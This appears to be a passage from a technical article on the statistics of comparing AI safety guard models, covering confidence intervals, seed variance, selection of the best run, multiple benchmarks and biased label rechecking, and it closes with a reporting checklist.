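For these examples, a standard approximation to the bootstrap gives confidence intervals for the change in F1 of −3.1 to +2.1 points for guard X and +1.5 to +6.5 points for guard Y. Guard Y's gain in F1 is therefore statistically significant, though its gain in accuracy is not. But guard Y also flags 370 items, compared with the SFT guard's 310, and lowering the SFT guard's threshold might have had much the same effect.

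For plain accuracy, the bootstrap adds little. Wang shows that it gives essentially the same answer as the direct variance formula and the sign test, which is the same coin-toss calculation as exact McNemar. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the score is complicated, as F1 is, or the items are sampled in a complicated way.

All the approximate methods become unreliable near a perfect score. The 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and so does a bootstrap, because the sample contains no mistakes to redraw. Yet a guard that was wrong on 3% of such prompts would get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

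### What overlapping intervals mean

Ferrao and colleagues report the average F1 of their two GRPO models with 95% bootstrap intervals. The model trained with the label reward alone averages 0.818 [0.807, 0.830], and the one trained with the intent reward added averages 0.836 [0.824, 0.847].

The intervals overlap, but the difference can still be significant. If the two scores were independent and their intervals equally wide, the intervals would not separate until p fell to about 0.006, which is far stricter than a threshold of 0.05. The paper instead notes that each average lies outside the other model's interval. That test is too lenient, because independent scores can pass it with p as high as 0.17.

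It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Each published interval implies a standard error of about 0.59 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.59 = 0.83 points. That gives an interval of about +0.2 to +3.4 points and a p-value of about 0.03. Both models classified the same prompts, so a paired bootstrap would probably give a narrower interval. The choice of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

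Each interval describes one trained model, however, so neither includes the variation between training runs.

### Different answers to the same item

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same item, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test items. Averaging several sampled verdicts per item reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged.

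How much it helps to sample several answers per item depends on the test. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Sampling two answers per item instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

Averaging helps more in paired comparisons because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For models near 50% accuracy, a significant result requires a gap of about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

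If a guard gives direct verdicts, researchers can read the probability of "unsafe" from the model without sampling. For reasoned verdicts, Miller advises against turning off the randomness in sampling unless the guard will run that way in use. Without randomness, a model will always be right on a true-or-false item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of items, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

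The spread between repeated test runs, which researchers sometimes use as their only error bar, leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard-8B six times on the same 543 DynaBench dialogues, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. At an accuracy of about 75%, the choice of dialogues alone gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the spread between runs greatly understates the uncertainty.

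The spread is still worth reporting because it can be very large. WildGuard averaged an F1 of 20.9% on DynaBench, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points.

Small tests make prediction noise much worse. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on tests of 30 or 40 problems, where one problem is worth about 3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Running the same model on different hardware also changed its score by up to 8 points.

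In a retest of small models that had learned reasoning by distillation and then gone through RL, most of the gains from RL fell within the range of the starting model's scores across repeated runs. RL had a clearer effect on base models that had not been distilled. Guard benchmarks usually have many more items than the benchmarks in that retest, so their scores vary less. But guards that have already learned to reason by imitation are in a similar position to the distilled models, so a one-point gain from RL is worth comparing with the range of the starting guard's repeated scores.

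### Luck in training

Chance affects training too, through the order of the data and the rollouts the model samples. A paired test on one SFT model and one RL model can detect whether those two models differ, but even with more test items, it can't establish that RL would produce a better guard if the developers trained both again.

Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs of models differed significantly than chance variation in the test items would explain, while on another benchmark fewer did. A small p-value can therefore reflect a lucky training run instead of a better method.

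For guards, the best available measure is the standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points in average F1 that Ferrao and colleagues found when they repeated DPO. If each method's results vary from run to run with standard deviation s, the number of runs needed per method for 80% power is

runs = 2 × 7.85 × s² / gain²

If s = 1.0, detecting a gain of 1.2 points requires 11 SFT models and 11 RL models. Detecting a two-point gain would require about four of each, or slightly more because so few runs give a poor estimate of s.

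If the average F1 of GRPO runs also had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the conclusion about the intent reward would change. The difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 1.4 points from training and 0.8 from the test items, or 1.6 in total. The interval for the 1.8-point gain would widen to about −1.4 to +5.0, which includes zero. GRPO may vary less than this, because the DPO figure includes the effect of using different preference pairs. Repeating the GRPO runs with each reward would show whether the gain exceeds the variation between runs.

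### The best of ten runs

Choosing among runs makes this variation look like a gain. Ferrao and colleagues reported two DPO models. The better one had an average F1 of 0.812, but the ten runs it came from averaged 0.795.

The gain over SFT is 2.0 points for the selected run but only 0.3 for the average run. With ten runs, the 95% interval for the average gain is about −0.4 to +1.0 points, and it would be wider if it included chance variation in the single SFT model.

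Picking the best run can by itself produce numbers like these. The best of ten equally good runs scores, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviation of 0.010 here, that would be a score of 0.810.

Choosing a run by its validation score is a sensible way to pick a guard to deploy, and the chosen model did score 0.812. But a developer who runs DPO once should not expect two extra points. A fair comparison of the methods would use the average score of each, or the best of ten runs of each. The SFT model was also selected, but from six learning rates rather than ten repeats at the best one.

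An SFT control that gets fewer tuning attempts than the RL model also starts at a disadvantage. Hoover and colleagues list three learning rates, five batch sizes and three numbers of rollouts for GRPO, or 45 possible combinations. Researchers should report how many settings they tried for both the RL model and the SFT control.

### Many benchmarks at once

Guard papers often test on many benchmarks and highlight the largest gains. Even if two guards are equally good, each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. The GuardReasoner paper used 13 benchmarks. If these were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%.

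The simplest remedy is to name one main score before testing and treat the rest as exploratory. If every benchmark matters, Holm's method limits the overall risk of a false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the smallest is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, but the second is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so only one of the three results below 0.05 remains significant.

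One lucky training run could raise a model's scores on every benchmark, so consistent gains are weaker evidence than they look. YuFeng-XGuard's reasoned verdicts improved in all eight test groups after GRPO. If each group were an independent coin toss, this would happen by chance in only 1 of 256 cases, but the groups aren't independent because all eight scores come from the same two trained models.

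Averaging over benchmarks avoids picking out the best one, but a small benchmark can contribute most of the average's noise. Suppose a study has four benchmarks with 2,000 items each and one with 100, and exactly one of the two guards is correct on 6% of the items in each benchmark. The average over the four large benchmarks has a standard error of 0.27 points. Adding the small one with equal weight doubles that to 0.54, and its 100 items account for 83% of the variance. Wang similarly argues that averaging a test of about 10,000 questions with one of about 100 is likely to be worse than using the larger test alone.

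For example, the intent reward raised average F1 by 1.8 points over five benchmarks, but the gain would be 0.9 without XSTest. XSTest has 450 prompts and the ToxicChat test set has 2,853, so each XSTest prompt counts about six times as much in the average. The 5.4-point gain on XSTest corresponds to roughly 18 to 26 fewer mistakes. A difference that large would rarely come from the chance selection of prompts, so the improvement on XSTest is probably real for these two models. It is weaker evidence of a general improvement, because about two dozen prompts of one unusual kind account for more than half of the 1.8-point gain.

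The smallest GuardReasoner model's gain from DPO depends even more on one benchmark. About three quarters of the 1.0-point gain that Liu and colleagues got came from detecting refusals in 499 XSTest responses, where F1 rose by 10.4 points.

Researchers can weight benchmarks by size, as Liu and colleagues do within each task, but then the largest benchmark dominates the average. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's difference by its standard error and combining the results, weighted by how much each benchmark matters. Whatever the weights, publishing each benchmark's difference with its confidence interval lets readers check whether a single benchmark accounts for the average difference.

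### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels lower even a perfect guard's score. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy between two guards shrinks on average to (1 − 2e) times the true difference. With 5% wrong labels, a true gain of 1.2 points appears as 1.08 on average. Systematic errors are more serious because they favour whichever guard makes the same mistakes.

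Liu and colleagues tried to correct benchmark label errors in their evaluation of GuardReasoner. They sampled cases in which the 8-billion-parameter model disagreed with the benchmark label and had three annotators relabel them. The annotators could see the model's verdict and explanation. They agreed with each other 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. With the new labels, the model's average F1 rose from 84.09% to 90.98%.

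Other developers' models gained less on every task:

| Task | GuardReasoner 8B | Another leading model | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 81.09% to 89.92% | GPT-4o with reasoning: 78.00% to 81.28% | 68.47% to 69.37% |
| Harmful responses | 81.22% to 86.98% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 77.04% to 80.51% | 64.97% to 66.88% |
| Refusals | 89.96% to 96.05% | GPT-4: 90.27% to 90.53% | 56.32% to 60.82% |

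On refusals, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of GuardReasoner before the relabelling and 5.5 points behind afterwards. The relabelling gives good evidence that these benchmarks contain many doubtful labels, but it can't be used to rank the models. The annotators checked only items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, so every changed label counted in its favour, and wrong labels that matched its answers stayed in place.

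Rechecking only the labels that one guard disagrees with biases the comparison in that guard's favor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and guards A and B each give the true answer 90% of the time, independently of each other and of the label errors. Both score 86.0% on the original labels. If annotators recheck only A's apparent errors and judge them perfectly, they correct 45 labels. A's score rises to 90.5% and B's to 89.6%, so A leads by 0.9 points although the guards are equally good. If the annotators also accept ten of A's real mistakes because they find its explanations persuasive, A reaches 91.5% and B falls to 88.8%. The lead is then 2.7 points, more than most of the reported gains from RL.

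A fairer way to check the labels when comparing two guards would be to review the items on which exactly one guard matches the label. In the first example, that means 60 items instead of 1,000. With only two possible labels, the guards must agree on the other 940, so correcting those labels wouldn't change the difference in accuracy. The annotators should see the policy and the content but not the guards' verdicts. If their corrections made the SFT guard right instead of the RL guard on a net six items, each guard would be right on 30 of the 60 and the RL guard's gain would disappear.

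A check designed for F1 would also need a random sample of the remaining items, because their labels affect the totals in the formula.

### Half a point on 543 dialogues

On DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' label-only SFT model scored half a point of F1 higher than their model trained with reasoning SFT and GRPO, which corresponds to three or four of the 543 dialogues.

The paper doesn't report the share of dialogues that only one model got right. If that share was 10%, which seems low for two such different recipes, the 95% interval for the effect of adding reasoning and GRPO would be about −3.2 to +2.2 points. With Wang's rule of thumb, it would be about −4.1 to +3.1. Even at the 10% rate, detecting a real half-point difference with 80% power would take about 31,000 dialogues.

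Errors in the test labels add more doubt. Hoover and colleagues had people check 25 of the test dialogues and found that 96% of the labels were right, so one was wrong. An error rate from 0.1% to 20% would fit that result. At 4%, about 22 of the 543 labels would be wrong, several times as many as the three or four dialogues that separate the models.

The result therefore makes a five-point advantage for reasoning and GRPO on new rules unlikely, at least for these two models. A two-point advantage, which is as large as most of the gains reported elsewhere, is still possible. The result also gives no reason to think that label-only SFT is better. On WildGuard, the model trained with reasoning and GRPO beats the label-only SFT model by 14.8 points, which is far too large a gap for the choice of test items to explain.

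AdaGuard's result on the same 543 dialogues is also less certain than it looks. RL gave the largest version a net gain of 11 correct verdicts. This gain would be significant in an exact McNemar test only if the SFT and RL versions differed in correctness on at most 25 dialogues.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that credits RL with a small gain should report:

- the number of items and violations in each test set, and how many items only the SFT model or only the RL model got right;
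- the difference between the models with a 95% interval, from a paired bootstrap if the score is F1;
- precision and recall at the threshold used, so that readers can see whether the guard only flags more or less;
- the number of verdicts sampled per item, and the software and settings used for both models;
- the number of training runs and settings tried for each method, the average and spread of the runs, and how the authors chose the published model;
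- every benchmark tested, the main score chosen in advance, and any correction for multiple comparisons;
- which labels people rechecked, how they selected them, and whether they could see a model's verdict;
- for a claim that two methods perform equally well, the largest difference that the interval still allows.
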